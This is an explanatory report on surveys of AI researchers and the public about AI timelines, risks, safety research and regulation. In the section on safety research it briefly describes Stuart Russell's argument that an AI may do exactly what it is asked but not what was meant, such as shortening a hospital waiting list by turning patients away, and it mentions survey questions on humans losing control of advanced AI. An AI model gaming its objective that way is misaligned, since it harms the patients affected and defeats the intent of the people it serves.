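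Researchers and the public mostly agreed about the harms. Both groups most often selected disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Their rankings first differed at fourth place, where the public put worse customer service and researchers put reduced social interaction. They disagreed much more about the benefits. Thirty-six percent of the public did not believe AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of researchers. Three-quarters of researchers expected better access to education. Researchers therefore seem to be more optimistic because they expect more good from AI, not because they see fewer dangers.

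### Sorting people by their mix of hopes and fears

In their 2025 comparison of scientists and the public, Bao, Calice and Brossard measured the perceived risks and perceived benefits of AI separately. If they had asked only about the balance between the two, a person who thinks both are enormous could have given the same answer as a person who thinks both are trivial. The researchers then used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers.

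The method assumes that the sample is a mixture of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answer to every question. Software starts with a guess at these answers and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. It then uses these probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. Analysts try different numbers of groups, compare how well each version fits the data, and name the groups in the version they choose.

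In an invented example, two groups of respondents both typically rate benefits at 4.5 out of 5, but the first typically rates risks at 4.5 and the second at 2. In both groups, ratings follow a bell curve around the typical value, with a standard deviation of one point. If a respondent rates risks at 4 and benefits at 5, the benefit rating fits both groups equally well, but the risk rating is much closer to the first group's typical rating. Together, the two ratings are about 6.5 times as likely to come from a member of the first group as from a member of the second. If the groups are the same size, the respondent has an 87 percent chance of belonging to the first.

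O’Donovan and colleagues give the shares that Bao, Calice and Brossard found:

| Group | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

"Ambivalent" people see both high risks and high benefits. They were the largest group among scientists, and about twice as common among them as among the public. "Ambiguous" presumably refers to people with middling ratings. If skeptics see high risks and low benefits, as the name suggests, then about 50 percent of scientists and 47 percent of the public were in one of the two groups that see high risks. The two populations would then differ mainly in how much benefit they expect, as the UCL survey also found.

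The groups and their percentages are less exact than the decimals suggest. The analysis puts each person in a single group, even someone near the border between two, and choosing a different number of groups would change the percentages. The analysts also chose the groups' names. An earlier paper by Bao, Krause and colleagues, *Whose AI?*, used a related method, latent class analysis, to divide a nationally representative sample of 2,700 Americans by the risks and benefits they saw in AI.

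The scientists answered in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the percentages may be out of date. The general pattern probably still holds, since the AI Impacts survey of October 2023 also found that many researchers thought both very good and very bad outcomes were real possibilities.

### AI as a "normal technology"

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the written answers that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to earlier inventions such as electricity and the internet. On this view, AI's dangers depend mainly on how people deploy it. The UCL team's best evidence is that nearly a quarter of the answers were about bad or careless use.

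This evidence is weaker than it looks, because we can infer little about how powerful a person expects AI to become from their worries about its use. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years may be most afraid of what a dictator or a criminal would do with it, and the team would then code their answer as malicious use. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have had something fairly modest in mind. Still, if half the group considers AGI inevitable, it seems unlikely that most of them regard AI as just another technology.

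O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already clearly concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". There may be good arguments for this, but the share of people who name a risk as their top worry isn't one of them. Few homeowners would name fire as their main worry about their house, yet most insure against it. A government deciding how much effort a risk deserves needs to know how likely it is, how bad it would be and what could be done about it, and the UCL question covered none of these.

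## Have researchers come to expect advanced AI sooner, and to fear it more?

Researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences have come to expect advanced AI sooner. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts' respondents as a group gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 percent chance of existing by 2060. In October 2023, that date was 2047. They didn't come to fear it more. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent both times, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent.

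### The first large poll

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040. Respondents expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to follow in less than thirty years. They saw about a one in three chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

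*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates". It gives Müller and Bostrom's result as midcentury, the 2016 AI Impacts survey's as 2061, and the 2023 survey's as 2047. These dates don't show a consistent shift, because the second is later than the first. If they formed a trend, researchers' estimates would have moved later for a few years and then earlier.

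It is better not to treat these survey results as a trend. Müller and Bostrom combined four very different groups. One was the audience of a conference on artificial general intelligence, who presumably find the idea more plausible than most AI researchers do. The overall median therefore depended on how many people from each group replied. If twice as many members of the Greek association had answered, the median date could have moved without anyone changing their opinion.

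Müller and Bostrom also used a less demanding definition of HLMI than AI Impacts did, so one would expect their respondents to give an earlier date even if the two groups agreed completely.

The risk figures are a little easier to compare because both teams asked about outcomes on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. AI Impacts' respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined average of 31 percent in 2022 and 27 percent in 2023, close to the one in three a decade earlier. The samples are too different for the comparison to prove much, but it doesn't support the idea that fear has grown steadily.

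### Four surveys side by side

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 questions almost word for word in 2022 and 2023, which makes its surveys the best evidence on change. The 2019 governance survey covered some of the same topics at the same two conferences. However, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues "reworded or altered many questions", so the 2019 column is only roughly comparable.

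| | 2016 | 2019 (reworded) | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Sampling frame | NeurIPS and ICML authors | NeurIPS and ICML authors | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Authors at six venues |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely good outcome, median probability | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome, median probability | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
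| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 68% | 70% |

The 2019 survey defined HLMI as machines that can do every or almost every task that people can do, a looser standard than AI Impacts' "every task". This difference affects the predicted date of HLMI, and it may also affect the probabilities of good and bad outcomes, since respondents were judging the effects of a somewhat different machine.

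Apart from the wider range of venues, the one change in 2023 was an extra example about bias in AI, which Grace and colleagues showed to half of the people who answered the question on safety research. The example made no difference to the answers.

### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

Until 2022 the forecast date for HLMI had hardly moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey. HLMI was 45 years away for the respondents of 2016 and about 37 years away for those of 2022. An early report, *2022 AI expert survey results*, used a preliminary date of 2059 and described the timeline as "about eight years shorter". Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys and don't reflect a change in the forecast date.

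Researchers expected HLMI sooner in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. The surveys were about fourteen months apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The forecast date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved from 2059 to 2047, or from 37 years away to 24. The date for a 10 percent chance moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

The difference between the two years is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared them with Yuen's test, which compares averages after dropping the highest and lowest answers, so that a few people who expect HLMI in a thousand years don't skew the result. If researchers' expectations had been the same in both years, a difference this large would occur in about one in ten thousand such comparisons.

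The shift also doesn't depend on how the question is asked. Respondents who are given years and asked for probabilities have always predicted later dates than those who are given probabilities and asked for years. In 2023 the first group's 50 percent date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years, which combined both formats.

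The shift toward earlier dates is more reliable than the exact year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgment, and that the published dates depend on these choices. A different method might well have given a date other than 2047, but it would probably have changed the 2022 survey's date too, so the difference between the two dates should depend less on the method than either date does.

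Researchers didn't come to agree with one another, either. The margin of error around the average forecast is narrower in 2023, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample rather than to greater agreement.

### What moved less

Forecasts for more specific achievements changed much less than the forecast for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay, in identical words in 2022 and 2023. The expected date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was only one year. The change was smaller partly because respondents expected most of the tasks within about a decade, which left less room for the dates to move. But it was also proportionally smaller, at one year out of about ten compared with 13 out of 37 for HLMI. Researchers seem to have revised their expectations for the distant future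 more than those for the next few years.

Most of the task forecasts had moved later since 2016. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about that year, only three had earlier dates in the later surveys. The format of the question partly explains this. Suppose respondents in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2021. In 2022, those who filled in dates had to say how many years away it was, and the smallest possible answer was zero. The new date had to be later than 2021, even if most people thought AI had already done the task.

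The forecast date for full automation of labor moved from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023. In each survey, it was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI, a gap that may come largely from the wording of the questions. A writer covering "AI timelines" could therefore report that researchers expected advanced AI later in 2022 than in 2016, or that their views hadn't changed, depending on which question the writer used. Between 2022 and 2023, both dates moved earlier.

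Researchers' impressions of their own specialties don't explain the change well. AI Impacts asked whether progress in the area where they had worked longest was faster in the first or the second half of their time there. In 2016, 67 percent chose the second half, compared with 56 percent in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023. Researchers in 2023 were therefore a little less likely to see their own area as speeding up than those in 2016, even though they expected HLMI much sooner.

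Grace and colleagues also used these specialties to check how many years away the forecast put HLMI. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, then assumed the same pace would continue. If someone with ten years in an area thinks it covered 30 percent of the distance in that time, the remaining 70 percent would take another 23 years. The median for 2023 was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly.

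Opinions about what would happen after HLMI were even more stable. Some people argue that once AI does nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right. The median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI rose from 50 percent in 2016 to 60 percent in the two later surveys. In 2023, researchers mainly changed their estimates of when HLMI would arrive.

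### After 2023

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and has since announced the results. The full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expectations moved earlier again. The announcement gives no year to compare with 2047, so the table stops at 2023. The round took place before much of the recent progress in AI, so even these answers may be out of date.

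Forecasts from outside the profession have also moved earlier. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public post and update forecasts, the median date for human-level AI went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Metaculus users aren't a sample of AI researchers, and their milestone differs from HLMI. Still, it would be surprising if researchers had come to expect human-level AI later over those two years.

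### Have the worst fears grown?

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but 2 percent in 2019. The altered questions in 2019 are a simpler explanation for the lower figure than fear dropping by more than half in three years and then returning to exactly its old level.

The median chance respondents gave the extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, but the share who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent to 38 percent. In 2022, slightly more such respondents would have raised the median to 10 percent, while in 2023 it would have taken many more.

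High estimates of the risk became more common at first. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 to 9 percent. These groups were small, around ten people in 2016 and about 50 in 2022, but the margin of error on the difference is only about three percentage points, so the six-point rise is probably not due to chance.

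The higher estimates then seem to have fallen. In 2022, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 14 percent, so the upper half of the answers must have averaged between 23 and 28 percent. In 2023, the mean was 9 percent, so the upper half must have averaged between 13 and 18 percent, at least five percentage points lower than the year before. These averages don't show how many researchers still answered 50 percent or more, and that share could have fallen by less than the average did.

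The fall in the mean is too large to be explained by chance. Even if the 2022 answers were as spread out as those to the 2023 extinction question, the margin of error on the 2022 mean would be only about two points. Most of the probability that left the worst category went to the middle of the scale, where the means for "neutral" and "good on balance" each rose by three points. The mean for "extremely good" fell from 24 to 23 percent.

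Over the longer period, the clearer change is that researchers became less optimistic about HLMI. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in both later rounds. The typical researcher in 2022 thought an extremely bad outcome no more likely than the typical researcher in 2016 did.

AI Impacts first asked the extinction question in 2022, in two versions. One was about extinction caused by future AI advances, and the other was about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median estimates were 5 and 10 percent, respectively, in both 2022 and 2023.

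Respondents answer the question about outcomes on the assumption that HLMI will arrive, so expecting it in 2047 rather than 2060 makes no difference to their answers. For example, a researcher might think in both 2022 and 2023 that HLMI, once built, has a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster, but raise their estimate of the chance of HLMI within 25 years from 30 to 60 percent. The probability that HLMI arrives in that period and leads to disaster would double, from 1.5 to 3 percent, but the researcher's answer to AI Impacts would be 5 percent in both years. Researchers can therefore have good reason to find the danger more pressing without thinking that HLMI itself is more dangerous.

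### More support for safety research

AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, defined as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. The share who answered "more" or "much more" rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise between those years is about twice the margin of error. The two-point rise in 2023 could easily be chance.

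Support grew while the forecast date for HLMI stayed the same, and barely changed when that date moved 13 years earlier. Earlier timelines therefore can't explain most of the increase in support. Zhang and colleagues had already found 68 percent support in 2019. If their question is close enough to AI Impacts' to compare, the whole increase happened within three years of the first survey, well before ChatGPT.

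Demand for safety research may still be growing even if the share of respondents who want it prioritized more stays the same. Respondents judge its priority "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and that current level changes between surveys. Suppose society doubled its spending on safety research between two surveys. A respondent who was satisfied with the old level should then answer "less" or "about the same". If 70 percent still answer "more", they are asking for more spending than the people who gave the same answer before.

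The survey also described an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask but not what they meant. A system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list, for example, might turn patients away. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated this problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents had in 2016. In 2023, 54 percent called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field. Even so, respondents didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

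Respondents became slightly less dismissive of other people's worries, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The share who thought that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research at least "to a large extent" fell from 59 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2023. A survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 found a majority for slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but its question differed from those in the table.

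### Why fresh samples can't show a change of mind

The changes described so far all come from repeated cross-sectional surveys, so they may partly reflect new people entering the field rather than researchers changing their minds. AI research grew quickly over these years, and many 2023 respondents can't have been eligible in 2016.

Support for safety research can rise without any researcher changing their mind if newcomers favor it more and become a larger share of the field. Suppose 50 percent of established researchers want more safety research, compared with 75 percent of newcomers. When newcomers are 20 percent of the field, overall support is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 75 = 55 percent. When they are 60 percent, it is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 75 = 65 percent. A newspaper could report this ten-point rise as researchers "increasingly" favoring safety work.

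The share of researchers who wanted more safety research actually rose from 49 to 68 percent. By the same arithmetic, if newcomers had also gone from 20 to 60 percent of the field, they could account for all of that increase only if they were almost 48 points more favorable than established researchers. About 87 percent of newcomers would have wanted more safety research, compared with about 40 percent of the established group. A gap that wide is possible but seems unlikely, since seniority made little difference in 2023 to researchers' answers on a related question, how probable they considered an extremely bad outcome. Some established researchers probably changed their minds between 2016 and 2022.

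Turnover is an even weaker explanation for the jump in the HLMI date, because the field can't have replaced most of its members in fourteen months. Surveying more venues could also have changed the mix of respondents, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. Many individual researchers therefore probably came to expect HLMI sooner after 2022. The two averages don't show which researchers did, or whether some came to expect it later.

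Stable averages need the same caution, because individual researchers' views can change without moving the average. If half of all researchers had become twice as worried since 2016 and the other half had become half as worried, the median could still have stayed at 5 percent.

### Asking the same people twice

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues repeated the HLMI question to some of the people who had answered it for AI Impacts in 2016, and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The year by which the group gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving had moved from 2062 to 2076.

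The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so this is poor evidence that researchers had come to expect advanced AI later, though somewhat better evidence that they had not come to expect it sooner. Researchers first contacted in 2019 gave forecasts similar to those of the original sample, which is consistent with the forecast date not changing until 2022.

This panel covers years in which forecasts changed little. Nobody appears to have surveyed the same researchers in both 2022 and 2023, when the average forecast moved by 13 years. LEAP, the monthly expert panel, began only in 2025.

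In LEAP's eighth wave, reported in June 2026, members forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a milestone similar to HLMI. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

The experts' date is three years later than the 2023 AI Impacts survey's, but that doesn't mean researchers have become more cautious. Most of LEAP's experts work outside computer science. The milestone leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to reach than HLMI, but the 90th percentile is a high standard. The assumption that the milestone is reached this century also removes the latest dates from the answers. Without it, both medians would be at least as late and probably later.

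LEAP has also only just begun to repeat its questions. Comparing members' old and new answers will be useful only if FRI, which runs the panel, reports each answer as members gave it. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for debate about charity and global risks, records a correction to one result. FRI had reported it as if experts gave a scenario of rapid AI progress a 23 percent chance of being the closest match to the state of AI by 2030. The question actually asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario, and the average answer was 23 percent. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If that expert answers 40 percent in a later wave, they may only have changed their estimate of what other panelists think.

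## What rules do researchers want, and whom do they trust to make them?

Most AI researchers seem to want some regulation of AI, but survey teams have asked them about very few specific rules. Many also doubt that governments would regulate AI well or that companies would handle it responsibly if left alone.

Wanting regulation, wanting a particular rule and trusting the body that enforces it are different things. A researcher might think AI badly needs regulating but oppose a bill because it would create too much paperwork for small university labs, and also distrust the agency that would enforce it. That person could look like a supporter or an opponent of regulation in a survey, depending on the question.

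### Trust in 2019

The 2019 governance survey by Zhang and colleagues is old but still has the most detailed results on whom researchers trust to shape AI in the public interest. The table shows the researchers' average ratings, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), beside those from the 2018 survey of US adults.

| Organization | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organizations (e.g., AAAI) | 2.12 | 1.35 |
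| Intergovernmental research organizations (e.g., CERN) | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | – |
| Partnership on AI (companies, academics and civil society groups) | 1.89 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| US military (US-based researchers only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
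| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | – |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | – |

Researchers' ratings in the table varied much more than the public's, from 0.38 to 2.12 compared with 0.78 to 1.56. Researchers gave only the two kinds of scientific organization an average of at least 2, "a fair amount of trust", and Zhang and colleagues note that such bodies currently play a fairly small part in developing and managing AI. Researchers may be partial to them, since the questionnaire's example of a non-governmental scientific organization was AAAI, one of the field's own societies. But the public trusts scientists too, and gave its highest rating, 1.56, to both university researchers and the US military.

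Researchers and the public disagreed most about the military. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military less than half the rating the public gave it. The public's rating may have little to do with AI, because 83 percent of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence that the military would act in the public interest in general.

Comparing an international group of researchers with the American public could exaggerate the other gaps in trust, so the researchers who worked in the United States are a fairer comparison. They rated the UN 1.77 and the US government 1.11, while the public's ratings were 1.06 and 1.05, respectively. These researchers trusted the US government about as much as the public did, but they trusted international bodies far more and the military far less.

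Trust also varied with where respondents had studied. Those with a first degree from China gave Chinese technology companies an average trust rating of 1.29, compared with 0.46 from those with a US degree. They also rated Western companies higher (1.56 compared with 1.16), so loyalty to Chinese companies can't fully explain the difference.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because most organizations received ratings from about 100 to 130 researchers each, which gives a margin of error of 0.1 to 0.2 points. Members of the public also answered slightly different questions from the researchers, about their confidence in each organization to develop AI or to manage it. The paper's averages for the public are slightly inconsistent. Facebook's average is 0.78 in one table, but another table gives 0.85 and 0.91 for the two separate questions, and their average can't be lower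 than both.

The ratings also date from 2019, when OpenAI was a research group that few people outside the field had heard of. Its score doesn't show how much researchers trust it now.

### The problems they wanted managed

Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for "tech companies and governments to carefully manage" thirteen issues over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Researchers gave their highest average ratings to these five:

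- bias in criminal justice (2.59)
- the safety of self-driving cars (2.58)
- failures of critical AI systems (2.57)
- data privacy (2.55)
- mass surveillance (2.53)

The exact order of the thirteen issues means little, because nine of them had averages between 2.40 and 2.59 and each average has a margin of error of about 0.1.

The public rated every issue as important, with averages from 2.47 to 2.62. Researchers gave somewhat lower ratings to bias in hiring (2.18), unemployment caused by technology (2.27) and keeping AI in line with human values (2.35). The only large gap was over the risks of competition between the United States and China, which researchers rated at 1.77 and the public at 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may believe in these risks but doubt that careful management by companies and governments would reduce them. Researchers with a first degree from China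 rated the issue at 2.26, compared with 1.59 among those with a first degree from Europe.

High ratings on this question are weak evidence that researchers want laws, because it covered action by companies and governments together. Someone who gave data privacy a 3 might want a strict law, or might want companies to improve their own practices. Respondents also didn't have to choose between issues, so they could rate nearly all of them as important.

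### Military work

Researchers had firm opinions about military uses of AI, and those opinions depended heavily on the use. Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on three applications. About 74 percent opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and 58 percent opposed it strongly. About 40 percent opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies. Only 14 percent opposed work on military logistics, and respondents on average slightly supported it.

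Those who opposed an application then chose from a list of things they would do if their own organization took it up. For autonomous weapons, the shares of everyone who had received the question were:

- avoid working on the project (55 percent)
- raise the matter with a superior (51 percent)
- sign a petition (45 percent)
- resign or threaten to resign (31 percent)
- speak out publicly to the media or online (25 percent)

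Respondents could tick "resign" without having to follow through, and the option also covered people who would only threaten to resign. The figure for petitions is easier to believe, because thousands of Google employees had signed one against Project Maven the year before. Google then decided not to renew the contract. In the survey, 59 percent supported that decision and 9 percent opposed it, although respondents had first read a short description of the employees' reaction, which may have made some of them more likely to agree.

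Respondents who gave these answers do not necessarily support a law. A respondent could think it is wrong for researchers to build autonomous weapons and still oppose a treaty against them, perhaps because they expect other countries to cheat. Another could support such a treaty but see nothing wrong with doing the research until one exists.

O'Donovan and colleagues report that, when asked in the 2024 UCL survey about changes to government funding for different areas of AI, researchers clearly preferred healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. This fits the 2019 results, but a researcher could be unenthusiastic about extra military funding simply because they would rather spend the money on hospitals.

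### Reviewing and sharing research

Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule that would apply to researchers themselves, pre-publication review, in which an institution discusses the ethical implications of research before publishing it. Twenty percent of respondents strongly agreed and 39 percent somewhat agreed that machine learning institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practice it. Those who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to agree.

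The idea was topical. OpenAI had recently released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller version, because it feared malicious use. In 2020, the NeurIPS conference began requiring a broader impact statement with each paper, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

But the survey proposed only "a strong norm or policy" of holding serious discussions and didn't specify who could block publication. The 59 percent of researchers who supported it did not necessarily want institutions to suppress dangerous results.

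But they also favored openness. Eighty-four percent thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods. Only 22 percent thought the same of the trained model, the finished system that others could run or adapt, but another 31 percent thought researchers needed a very strong reason not to share it. More than half therefore wanted sharing to be at least the strong default even for the trained model, the part of the work that is easiest to misuse.

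### Who should regulate

In July and August 2023, Axios, Generation Lab and Syracuse University polled 213 computer science professors at leading US universities. According to Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023), they gave these answers on who should regulate AI:

| Preferred regulator | Professors |
|---|---|
| A federal agency | 37% |
| A global organization or treaty | 22% |
| Congress | 16% |
| The White House | 4% |
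| The private sector | 3% |

Nearly all the rest, about one in six, said that AI shouldn't or can't be regulated. This figure combines people who oppose regulation with people who would support it but think it's impossible.

A new US agency was the professors' most popular choice, and the article's headline is that experts favor one, but 63 percent did not choose it. Far more professors supported having some regulator than supported any particular one.

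US-based researchers in the 2019 survey trusted the UN much more than the US government, yet the professors preferred a federal agency to a global body. The samples differ, and a new agency isn't the same as "the US government". But a researcher could also trust the UN's intentions and doubt that nearly 200 countries could agree on rules and enforce them, so ratings of trust are a poor guide to whom researchers would put in charge.

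In a second poll in October 2023, 56 percent of 216 professors called AI company leaders "extremely disingenuous" or "somewhat disingenuous" in their calls for regulation. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) connects this result with the criticism that large AI companies want rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. The answers don't show how many professors had this in mind and how many thought instead that the executives wanted good publicity and would fight any serious law.

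When the same professors chose a single top priority for regulation, 34 percent chose misinformation, 20 percent national security, 5 percent job protection, and 4 percent elections. Few may have chosen elections because misinformation was a separate option, and many people fear misinformation largely for its effect on elections.

### Too little regulation or too much?

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the Pew report, compares experts and the public on regulation and trust. Pew asked whether people were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In both groups, more people said "not far enough". Among the public, 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans gave that answer, which suggests an overall figure close to 60 percent. Among experts, 21 percent were unsure,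 so at least about 40 percent must have said "not far enough".

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure whether government will go too far or not far enough | 21% | 16% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts and the public differ less on these questions than in their general feelings about AI. Forty-seven percent of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11 percent of the public. Still, more of the experts worried about too little regulation than about too much.

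Close to 60 percent of Americans feared too little regulation and 62 percent lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate, so at least a fifth must have held both opinions. Some of them may fear too little regulation because they doubt the government can regulate well. The Pew question measures whether people fear too little regulation more than too much, and someone can fear weak regulation without supporting any bill before Congress.

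McClain and colleagues report that 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to behave responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. The two groups had similar views on the government's ability to regulate.

The 2019 governance survey had found no such split. Industry researchers gave Google an average rating of 1.25 and OpenAI 1.21, slightly lower than the 1.40 and 1.55 from academics. The difference from Pew's result may be due to the small samples, with only 19 to 39 industry ratings for each organization, but it may also be due to which companies the surveys asked about. Pew asked about US companies in general, which for industry experts includes their own employer. The 2019 survey asked about named companies, most of which would have been competitors of an industry researcher's employer.

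Both Pew surveys took place before the change of US administration in January 2025, so the confidence in government and the fear of weak regulation may not hold today. The public seems to have become keener on regulation since then. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent of Americans want more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12 percent want less. Americans most trusted independent experts from outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. That is close to the researchers' preference for scientific organizations in 2019, though neither group has said what legal powers such experts should have.

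### Responsibility, training data and open models

In the UCL survey, two-thirds of researchers wanted "the people who create AI systems" to be "held responsible" for what those systems do in practice. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers of a technology have often found it easy to put the responsibility on its users.

It is hard to say how much the two-thirds agreed to. "Held responsible" could mean publicly criticized or made to pay damages whenever a system causes harm. "The people who create AI systems" could mean a company's owners or the engineer who wrote the code. A legislator would have to decide both points, and support might fall quickly among researchers who learned that the law applied to them personally.

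*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's full report on the survey, reports a disagreement between researchers and the public over whose job it is to make sure that AI is used safely. It also finds that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which presumably means in decisions about how society uses AI rather than what researchers build. If so, many researchers accept responsibility for the consequences of their work but would rather choose the work themselves.

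The question on training data was closer to an actual rule. Respondents chose what AI companies should be allowed to do with publicly available text and images. One in four would let companies train on all of it without restriction. More than 65 percent wanted companies either to get explicit permission from creators or to let them opt out. Forty-seven percent of academic researchers and 43 percent of those in industry chose explicit permission, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

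This result is striking because modern AI systems depend on huge amounts of text and images collected without permission. Industry researchers were not much less willing than academics to support the rule, which is evidence against the idea that academics supported it because it would restrict companies without affecting their own work.

Among people with an opinion, researchers and the UK public support explicit permission at nearly the same rate. Researchers appear stricter because only 37 percent of the public chose it in an earlier poll, but O'Donovan and colleagues point out that 25 percent of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of researchers. Without those answers, explicit permission has the support of 49 percent of the public and between 45 and 50 percent of researchers.

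Most researchers also agreed that advanced AI models should be open source, and a majority thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting the priorities of AI research. The team didn't define "open source", which some people take to mean that anyone can download the trained model and others take to mean that the code and training data must be public too. Researchers may support openness because it weakens the largest companies, because it lets others check results, or because they have always worked that way. They could hold any of these views and still accept a ban on releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, so the result doesn't show that most would oppose one.

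Almost all respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people, and women agreed more strongly than men. Large majorities worried that some members of the public would suffer more from AI than others, or benefit more from it. The near-unanimous agreement about regulators is less impressive than it would be for a rule about training data, because the item would not require companies to do anything and few people would object to a regulator "considering" something.

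Regulators care about whether AI systems can explain their decisions. When choosing between statements that weighed explanations against accuracy, researchers on average valued explanations less than the British public did. Researchers may know better how hard explanations are to produce, or they may worry less because they are less often subject to unexplained decisions.

### A case where the public wants law sooner

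In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel, for instance, pleasure or pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The percentages below combine the two levels of agreement, or the two levels of disagreement.

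| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree |
| Governments should never regulate it | 78% disagree | 70% disagree |
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagree | 31% agree, 41% disagree |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
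| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% agree | 85% agree |

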